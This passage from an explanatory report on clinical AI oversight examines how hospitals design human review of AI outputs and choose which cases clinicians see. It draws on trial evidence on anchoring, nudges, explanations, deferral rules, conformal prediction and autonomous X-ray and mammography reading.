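When the system's error rate is 1%, reviewers catch 60 errors and add 99 by wrongly overriding correct recommendations. Review still reduces total harm if the average caught error would have done more than 1.65 times as much harm as the average wrong override. For example, the 60 errors might include several antibiotic orders for patients with severe allergies, while most of the 99 wrong overrides only delay a routine blood test. The hospital should then keep the review even though it increases the number of errors.

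Review can also increase total harm while reducing the number of errors, if the errors it introduces are more severe. Suppose the sepsis software from the earlier sections could order antibiotics for all 144 patients it flags, of whom 24 have sepsis and 120 don't. A reviewing doctor correctly stops 110 of the unneeded orders but also stops four that patients with sepsis need. Review reduces the number of errors from 120 to 14. But if withholding a needed antibiotic does, on average, more than 27.5 times the harm of giving an unneeded one, the four wrong overrides do more harm than the 110 correct ones prevent. The harm of withholding depends on how long the delay lasts, so a doctor who reassesses the patient 20 minutes later will do much less damage than one who dismisses the alert for the night.

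The hospital therefore needs to know which errors reviewers catch as well as how many. A reviewer who catches only 20% of errors, including those that could kill someone, may prevent more harm than one who catches 60% but misses the most dangerous ones.

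## Designing the review step

The design of the review step may affect whether a clinician catches an error. The hospital decides what reviewers see, when they see it, how long they have and what they can do if they disagree. Researchers have tested some of these choices in trials, mostly with written cases.

### Four conditions that an auditor can check

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician is not enough to make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises their four conditions: reviewers must understand the system, have enough time to check its output, have the authority to disagree with it, and be able to step in when something is wrong. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) calls these epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional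 authority and intervention effectiveness.

Any hospital can write a policy that claims all four, so an auditor needs evidence of what happens on the ward.

| Condition | What an auditor can check | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask reviewers which patients the system is unsuitable for and what it most often gets wrong | Reviewers don't know that a sepsis score does worse in older patients |
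| Time | Compare the time spent on each approval with the time a careful review takes | Half of all approvals take less time than reading the note |
| Authority | Read the rule on rejecting outputs, and ask what happened to staff who rejected many | Accepting takes one click, but rejecting needs a manager's consent |
| Ability to intervene | Run a timed drill in which a reviewer stops an order and switches the system off | The order reaches the pharmacy first, or nobody on the night shift has the right login |

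What reviewers need to know depends on the software. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, users of an image-reading tool should at least know its tested performance, its known failures and which patients it was trained on. Users of a tool that writes summaries should know what it may leave out or reword. Users of agents need to know more, because agents act over several steps. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that clinicians may need to see what an agent has already done, what it will do next and when it will stop or ask for help.

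Software logs can provide evidence of how long reviewers spend looking at a prediction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used logs from 148 radiologists who received AI notifications about possible blood clots in the lungs. The logs recorded whether each radiologist moved the cursor over a notification to view the prediction, and for how long. Logs like these can show whether a reviewer opened the evidence before approving an output, but not whether they thought about it.

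A hospital should also write down how review works. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends specifying who reviews, when, with what information, with what power to override, and how they record the result. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, adds that the people responsible need both the authority and the technical means to deactivate a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also includes the ability of staff to keep working safely when the system is unavailable, so a drill should continue for a while after the reviewer switches the system off.

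### Who judges first

Hospitals can arrange the clinician's and the system's judgements in three ways. In a clinician-first review, the clinician records an answer before seeing the system's. In a system-first review, the clinician starts from the system's output. In an independent reading, the clinician and the system each produce an answer without access to the other's, and the clinician then compares the two.

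The best direct comparison did not find that system-first review lowered scores. The main argument against this order is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The comparison, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps first. The other group wrote their own answers, then pasted them into the AI along with the case. In both groups, the AI could then produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis.

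The system-first group scored 85% on average and the clinician-first group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The difference of 3.0 percentage points between the first two groups (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the system-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Average time per case was similar, at 631 seconds for the system-first group and 688 for the clinician-first group.

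These results don't show that system-first review is safer. The AI alone scored about 90%, and anchoring on advice that is usually right raises the average score. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial did not measure how often physicians caught wrong advice. The 75% was also based on the clinician-first group's own initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case twice.

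The trial found an unexpected problem with clinician-first review. The AI can anchor on the clinician's diagnoses, and its agreement then gives false reassurance. In the 58 cases the researchers checked, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases and 3% of system-first cases, even though the researchers had told the AI to disregard the clinician's answers.

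A hospital can prevent this by having the software produce its answer from the case alone and hide it until the clinician has submitted theirs. The two readings are then independent, which was not true for either group in the trial. Comparing them will still miss errors that the clinician and the software share, because no disagreement prompts a second look.

Other studies also found no clearly best design. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared AI input during physicians' reasoning with AI input afterwards, and both substantially improved accuracy over working unaided. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. They rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after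 seeing the AI's suggestions, but GPT-5 alone achieved 77.1%, so they left many of their own errors uncorrected.

Another option is to show the clinician organised information without a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this in 816 simulated emergency decisions about blood transfusion and neurosurgery. Information alone did not significantly improve accuracy over no AI support, and adding a recommendation did not significantly improve accuracy over information alone.

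Since the evidence on accuracy is inconclusive, the strongest reason to record the clinician's judgement first may be that it lets the hospital measure the effect of the advice. An auditor can compare the clinician's answers before and after the advice, and count how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. The first answer can be short, such as a yes or no to "Does this patient need antibiotics now?" before the prepared order appears.

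### Reminders and traffic lights

A hospital might hold reviewers fully responsible in the hope that they will check more carefully. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 physicians in China, who diagnosed ten written cases and then saw advice from ChatGPT. The researchers told one group that the physician was fully responsible, and another that responsibility was shared equally with the AI's developers. They reminded a third group about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's.

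| Group | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminder at the moment of disagreement | 71.7% |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), while full responsibility made almost no difference. Each group had only 24 physicians, and they knew which rules applied to them. The experiment measured overall accuracy rather than the catch rate. Liu and Wu warn that the reminders could lose their effect as clinicians get used to them.

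A reminder prompts the physician to look again but does not indicate whether the AI is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger intervention in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 physicians with AI training to assess six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw a "nudge" that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation.

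According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, the software set the light's color by averaging the confidence ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% average about 92%, so the light is orange even though one rating is low. A hospital that copied the design might also want to show the lowest rating.

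Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the earlier trial from the same university showed that trained physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice. But the true effect could be small, and the study design does not distinguish between several explanations for it.

Every physician in the nudge group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show whether one of them or the combination helped. The light also gave those physicians extra information, in effect a second opinion from other models. They may have examined the doubtful recommendations more closely, or they may have rejected whatever had a red light, an approach that would fail whenever the light was wrong. The trial also had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much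 of the damage from bad advice the nudge prevented.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three models were rating mistakes they had not made. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes and might give them high confidence. The other two models might share some of those mistakes because they learned from similar text.

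### Explanations and misplaced trust

Many designers add an explanation so that reviewers can check the system's reasoning, but whether this helps depends on its form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

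Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, counting only the top diagnosis in the ranked list. The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
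|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranked list was by far the worst format for catching errors. When the top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop searching for a diagnosis that isn't on it. Yet doctors learn to make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

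Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors. Their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong advice less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often as with the diagnosis alone. The reasoning seems mainly to have made them more willing to follow correct advice.

GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, so the radiologists who saw that format also had better advice than the other groups. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant when the researchers analysed only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded the cases where the format could matter most. The 30% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only four cases in which GPT-4 reasoned step by step and reached a wrong diagnosis.

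A hospital should therefore test an explanation format on wrong outputs before adopting it. Asking reviewers whether they find the format helpful is not enough, since the radiologists in this experiment rated all three as similarly helpful.

### Reviewing a draft after the conversation

In most of these trials, the clinician works on the case alongside the AI. Telehealth services can instead use asynchronous review, in which software talks to the patient and a physician reviews the result later. Without it, physicians may have to keep pace with the conversation. For example, the French service Alan assigned a doctor to every chat with its assistant, Mo, and required the doctor to rate each reply within 15 minutes.

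*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested asynchronous review with guardrailed AMIE, a Google system that interviews the patient by text but must not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second AI component checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

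The researchers used 60 invented scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants carried out the same interviews under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who or what had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

The reviewing physicians accepted 93.3% of AMIE's messages, with or without edits. After review, AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Review took physicians about 40% less time than full consultations by text had taken in an earlier study.

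But the physicians' edits reduced the quality of AMIE's diagnoses more often than they improved it (22% of scenarios versus about 7%). When the early-career physicians had written the draft, edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of scenarios, perhaps because weaker drafts leave more room for improvement. In 43% of cases, raters also judged that the reviewing physician had failed to edit the patient message appropriately.

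Reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up or misremembered, and often added advice to seek more urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the study's ratings captured such changes poorly. The researchers had not trained the reviewers for the task, and some reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient. Reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

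The reviewing physician needs to be able to contact the patient because a physician can't correct an answer that the system never obtained. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that the scenario writers had listed. This was more than either human group asked about, and a good clinician would not ask about all of them, but the reviewer may still need one of the missing answers. A review screen should let the physician send the patient a question without booking another consultation.

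The study has other limits. Actors reading from scenarios are easier to interview than many patients, and the clinicians in the comparison groups were doing an unfamiliar task. The time saving comes from a comparison with another study. Google funded the research and employed its authors. The researchers planted no errors, so an acceptance rate of 93.3% could reflect good drafts, lenient reviewers or both.

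### How many reviewers the hospital needs

The number of clinicians needed depends on how many outputs the system produces and how long a proper review takes:

Clinician hours per day = outputs per day × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a telehealth service drafts 240 treatment plans a day and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing every plan requires 24 clinician hours a day. If each reviewer can spend six hours of a shift on reviews, the service needs four reviewers. With fewer, reviewers must either work faster or leave cases unfinished.

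| Reviewers on duty | Clinician hours | Minutes per case if they finish all 240 | Cases unfinished if each takes six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 4.5 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 120 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 180 |

Reviewers who know that patients are waiting will feel pressure to rush. Managers will notice a backlog of 120 patients by the end of the day, but they may not notice that reviewers have halved the time they spend on each case, because a rushed approval looks the same in the record as a careful one. The service can reduce the pressure by limiting the system to 60 drafts a day for each reviewer on duty and sending further patients to an ordinary consultation.

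The estimate should include difficult cases. If 24 of the 240 plans take 20 minutes each and the rest take six, the work takes nearly 30 hours and needs five reviewers. The service must also measure review time, because AI assistance does not always make clinicians faster. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), a junior reader's median time per scan rose from 107 to 122 seconds with AI, and a senior reader's from 89 to 103. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study of chest X-rays, also found that reading took longer when the software's marks were on the image. The paper interprets this as readers finding suspicious areas quickly but then spending time verifying them.

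If the hospital can't afford enough reviewers, it can reduce the number of outputs or have clinicians review only selected cases. If it shortens every review instead, oversight will still look complete, but clinicians won't have enough time to review each output properly.

### Alerts and silencing

Alerts also use up reviewers' attention. Clinicians who receive many unhelpful alerts may start to dismiss them without reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. This is a serious risk with about six false sepsis alerts for every true one.

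One way to design the review step is to interrupt clinicians only for the most serious concerns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a language-model tool that Penda Health used in its Kenyan clinics. The tool checks the clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but must review a red one before continuing. The researchers recorded how many visits started with a red signal and how many still had one at the end, which shows whether clinicians acted on the warnings. Over time, visits with AI Consult became less likely to start with a red signal, which suggests clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes.

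A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 of these clinics. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. The trial compared the tool with ordinary care, so it can't show whether the three colours reduced alert fatigue.

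Hospitals can also let staff silence alerts. Without a mute, a patient whose sepsis score stays high for six hours could trigger 24 alerts. An eight-hour mute would reduce these to one, but staff would get no new alert if the patient deteriorated in the third hour. In the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, an eight-hour mute left the Epic score barely better than chance.

Muting an alert is safer if the mute ends when the patient's condition worsens, as well as after a set time. Suppose a doctor examines a patient after an alert and decides that blood loss explains the fast pulse. The doctor could record that reason and silence the alert for four hours. The mute would end early if the score rose by ten points or the blood pressure fell below a set limit. The patient's record should show that the alert is off, who silenced it and when it will return.

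Staff should not be able to silence alerts for a whole ward on their own authority, since that removes the check for patients nobody has examined. If they ask to, the threshold may be too low for that ward. The committee responsible for the system should then review the threshold and work out how many more cases a higher one would miss.

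## Choosing which cases a person must see

A hospital that uses exception review needs a rule for choosing which cases clinicians see.

### Two thresholds

The simplest rule puts two thresholds on the model's score. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a chest X-ray is abnormal. The software reports the X-ray as normal if the probability is below the lower threshold and books a CT scan if it is above the upper one. A radiologist reads all the X-rays in between.

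The right thresholds depend on how much harm each mistake does. Let p be the estimated probability of an abnormality, M the harm of missing one, U the harm of an unneeded scan and R the cost of a radiologist's reading. Clearing the film has an expected harm of p × M, and booking the scan has an expected harm of (1 − p) × U. If the radiologist is always right, a referral costs only R, which gives:

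Clear if p < R ÷ M

Act if p > 1 − (R ÷ U)

For example, if missing an abnormality is 200 times as bad as having a person read a film, and an unneeded scan is ten times as bad, the software should clear films with less than a 0.5% chance of being abnormal and book scans for those with more than a 90% chance. The table applies those thresholds to 1,000 invented films, 100 of them abnormal.

| Estimated probability | Films | Abnormal films | What happens |
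|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 400 | 1 | The software reports the film as normal |
| 0.5% to 90% | 560 | 61 | A radiologist reads the film |
| Above 90% | 40 | 38 | The software books a CT scan |

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without a person, here 440 of 1,000, or 44%. The system is wrong about three of those 440, or 0.7%. Since that figure combines one missed abnormality with two unneeded scans, a hospital should report each kind of error separately.

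It should also check which films the error rate is a percentage of. The missed film is 0.25% of the cleared films but 1% of the abnormal ones. The first figure can look reassuring simply because most films are normal. Even software that cleared films at random would be wrong about only 10% of those it cleared.

### Comparing the model with the clinician

Those thresholds assume that the radiologist is always right. Learned deferral drops this assumption and uses past cases to estimate who is more likely to be right about each new one. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) is an early formal treatment. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the best rule when every mistake counts equally:

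Refer if P(clinician is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

Here x is the information the model has about the patient. A system that follows this rule may refer a case when the model is 93% likely to be right, if a clinician is 97% likely to be. It may also keep a case when the model is only 70% likely to be right, if a clinician is less likely to be. In the second case, a hospital might prefer to order another test.

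*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes Google's CoDoC, which learns from past cases how the accuracy of a model and of clinicians varies with the model's score. For each past case it needs the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough. Suppose that, among 200 past films with scores near 0.5, the model was right on 120 and clinicians on 170. CoDoC would refer new films with similar scores to a clinician. In practice it tends to accept the model's answer when the score is very low or very high, and to refer the cases in between.

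On old British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual clinical process, without missing more cancers. In simulations, it cut the number of cases that clinicians had to read by two-thirds. Nobody used it to treat patients in this research. It also makes the same decision for any two patients with the same score, even if one has an unusual history that a clinician would notice.

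Most research on learned deferral has simulated the clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance. The model alone was correct on 92.0% of the findings, radiologists alone on 91.9% and radiologists with AI on 92.3%. Ordinary deferral, which chooses between the model and an unaided radiologist, reached only 92.0%. Adding a third option, referring the case to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases referred.

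That gain is large for three options that were almost equally accurate on average, but it comes from a small dataset, and the researchers had to pool the readings of several radiologists into one imaginary reader. The best version of the rule did not use the image, and a version that used only the type of finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, did about as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing which findings each kind of reader handles best, which a hospital could write down as a short list.

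A clinician's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in workshops. Their specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' method adjusts the deferral rule to the clinician's recent results, and it outperformed ordinary deferral in tests with simulated clinicians. In a hospital, it could learn only from cases that the system had referred and that someone had later verified. It would also let the software decide more cases alone as the radiologist got tired, when a hospital might do better to give the radiologist a break.

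### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Software that uses conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, chosen so that the set contains the true one at a stated rate, such as 90%. The system could act when the set contains only one answer and refer the case to a person when it contains several.

To build the sets, developers take, say, 999 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. For each patient, they calculate a mismatch score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true diagnosis. They then find the 900th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.65. The set for a new patient then includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.35. A film with a 90% probability of being abnormal gets the single answer "abnormal", while a film at 50% gets both answers and goes to a radiologist.

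The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, the new mismatch score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It will therefore be among the lowest 900 in 90% of cases, and in those cases the set contains the correct answer. This is true however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce many sets with more than one answer.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* reports how this worked for prostate biopsies. The original system made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction, it made one error in 794 predictions and flagged 22% as unreliable. On unusual types of tissue, errors fell from 44 to three, but the system flagged 80% of those cases, so pathologists would still have had to read most of them.

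The guarantee covers all patients together, but a hospital using exception review needs to know how often the system is wrong for the patients it handles alone. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows how much results for these two groups can differ when there are only two possible answers. A system could meet a 90% target by giving both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%, so that every case it handled alone would be wrong.

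Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification for choosing which cases a person must see. Developers set a confidence threshold so that, with high probability, accuracy among the cases above it reaches a stated level. This controls the error rate the hospital cares about, but strict accuracy targets require many more test cases.

Both methods can fail under distribution shift, because the old cases no longer represent the new ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports an extreme example in which prediction sets for kidney disease, meant to contain the correct answer for 90% of patients, did so for only 21% to 25% of patients in a second dataset. That dataset had only 97 patients and lacked seven of the model's 24 inputs, which had to be filled in with typical values. This one result doesn't show how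 often the guarantee fails.

Results that combine many hospitals can hide the problem. If the sets contain the truth for 84% of patients at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the average is 90%. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of cancellation in intensive-care records from 82 hospitals. The paper's method seemed to make the sets more reliable when the researchers pooled the hospitals. When they evaluated each hospital separately, the improvement shrank for all three of their models, and for one the sets were slightly less reliable with the method than without it.

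A hospital can restore the guarantee by repeating the calibration with its own patients. Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 tissue images from new clinics, and the sets again met their target. But someone has to diagnose those cases independently, and there may not be enough cases of rare diseases.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar patients

A model's confidence usually measures how strongly the patient's data point to one answer, not how closely the patient resembles those in the training data. Suppose a sepsis model trained only on adults associates a faster pulse with a higher risk. It would assign a very high risk, with high confidence, to a healthy newborn with a pulse of 150, because that pulse is far above the range for the healthy adults in its training data.

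In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on X-rays from a Boston hospital. When the networks were wrong about a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs, their average confidence was still between 70% and 83%.

The researchers then tried to correct the networks' confidence using Stanford data. They divided the log-odds of each prediction by a constant, a method called temperature scaling. The networks' confidence had been too low at Stanford, so the best constants were below 1, which made every prediction more extreme. With a constant of 0.75, a probability of 80% becomes 86%. In Boston, the scaling raised the average confidence of wrong answers to between 74% and 86%.

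One network gave a probability of at least 90% for a collapsed lung in 26 Boston X-rays and was wrong about eight of them. A system that acted on every score of at least 90% would have been wrong 31% of the time. Heat maps showed that the network had focused on the upper right lung in most of the correct cases and in all eight false alarms, so it may have learned where collapsed lungs usually appeared at Stanford rather than what they look like.

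*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the radiology model treated a synthetic image of an apple as a real X-ray, identified the apple as a breast prosthesis and remained highly confident when challenged. Its developer uses a separate check to reject images unlike those the model was built for, but warns that no confidence signal can fully solve the problem when an unfamiliar object resembles something the model has learned.

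A referral rule should therefore start with written exclusions, such as children or the wrong type of X-ray. The software should then refer any input that a separate check flags as unusual, and apply the two thresholds only to the remaining cases.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Clearing normal images is one of the best-studied uses of exception review. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two specialist radiologists judged 1,231 of the films (62.8%) "remarkable", meaning they showed something that mattered, and the other 730 unremarkable. The researchers calculated how many unremarkable films the tool could clear at three levels of sensitivity.

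If 1,000 patients had the same share of remarkable films as the study, about 628 would have a remarkable film and 372 would not. At a sensitivity of 99.0%, the tool would miss about six of the 628. At the matching specificity of 47.1%, it would correctly clear 175 of the 372.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal films cleared per 1,000 | Abnormal films missed per 1,000 | Coverage | Share of cleared films that are abnormal |
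|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 91 | 0.6 | 9% | 0.7% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 175 | 6.3 | 18% | 3.5% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 196 | 12.6 | 21% | 6.0% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 84 more normal films and misses about six more abnormal ones, or 15 films cleared for each extra miss. Lowering it again to 98.0% saves little work for the harm it risks, because it clears only 21 more normal films and misses another six abnormal ones, or about three cleared for each extra miss.

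These figures depend on the mix of patients. At an outpatient clinic where only 20% of films are abnormal, the 99.0% setting would clear 377 normal films per 1,000 and miss two abnormal ones, if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The estimate for the strictest setting is the least certain because its sensitivity of 99.9% implies only about one miss among 1,231 abnormal films. The true miss rate could be four times as high.

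Radiologists also missed findings. The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%, equivalent to 80 missed films per 1,000. When the researchers set the tool to the same sensitivity, it missed about as many films, but it missed critical findings in 27 films, compared with 14 for the reports. The tool needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% for its rate of critical misses to be no higher than that of the reports.

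According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, lead author Louis Plesner thinks the tool's errors were worse than radiologists' because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's condition. In one 67-year-old woman, a tumour looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, but the radiologist sent her for a CT scan. The tool would have cleared her film at the 98.0% setting but not at the two stricter ones. Plesner says hospitals should test one of these settings on new patients before using the tool widely.

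In an earlier study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink, a product designed to report normal films by itself. They compared its output with radiology reports for 1,529 patients.

| | ChestLink | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for any abnormality | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Sensitivity for critical abnormalities | 99.8% | 93.5% |
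| Specificity | 28.0% | 91.8% |

The difference in sensitivity makes the radiologists look worse than they were. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* quotes the researchers' warning that the comparison is not meaningful. ChestLink only has to avoid missing abnormalities, so it can label most normal films abnormal. A radiologist who did that would send many healthy people for more tests. Also, 64% of the findings missing from the reports were minor abnormalities that radiologists at these hospitals don't routinely mention.

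ChestLink correctly cleared 120 normal films, or 7.8% of the total, and wrongly cleared ten abnormal ones. About one in 13 of the films it cleared was abnormal, even though its sensitivity was above 99%. Only one of the ten had a critical finding, a subtle pneumonia. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023) notes that the original radiology report had missed it too. A cleared abnormality harms the patient only if a radiologist would have caught it, so hospitals should count the misses a radiologist would have caught as well as the total.

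### Breast screening with one reader or none

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI software to decide which examinations needed both. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), low-risk examinations went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and the software marked suspicious areas. The trial found more cancers with AI support. It also cut the number of readings by 44%, though at least one radiologist still read every examination.

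The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI strategy if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that condition. ecancer presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with no reduction or a small increase.

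A Spanish trial called AITIC tested clearing breast imaging examinations without any human reader. The trial included 31,301 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk category from 1 to 10. The AI strategy treated categories 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

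| | Two radiologists without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The workload fell by 63.6%, close to CoDoC's simulated saving. Cancer detection rose by 15.2% and recalls by 14.8%. The AI strategy failed the researchers' test for recalls, which allowed a relative increase of at most 5%. Based on the published percentages, it recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, or roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer.

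AITIC had a paired design, in which every woman's examination went through both strategies. This avoids a problem with using two separate groups, where one group might happen to include more women with cancer. The comparison depends only on the cancers that one strategy found and the other missed.

| | Found by standard reading | Missed by standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the AI strategy | 174 | 54 |
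| Missed by the AI strategy | 24 | Unknown |

If the strategies were equally good at finding cancer, a split as uneven as 54 to 24 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. This is strong evidence that the AI strategy as a whole found more cancers. The gain must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support, because clearing examinations can only lose cancers, and it accounted for 11 of the 24 that the AI strategy missed. A programme could keep that support and still have one radiologist read the low-risk examinations, as in MASAI.

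The other 13 cancers were in examinations that the software referred and the radiologists then judged normal. In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, because these 13 were also missed. The company also states that Transpara's approvals cover its use as an aid to radiologists but not autonomous reading.

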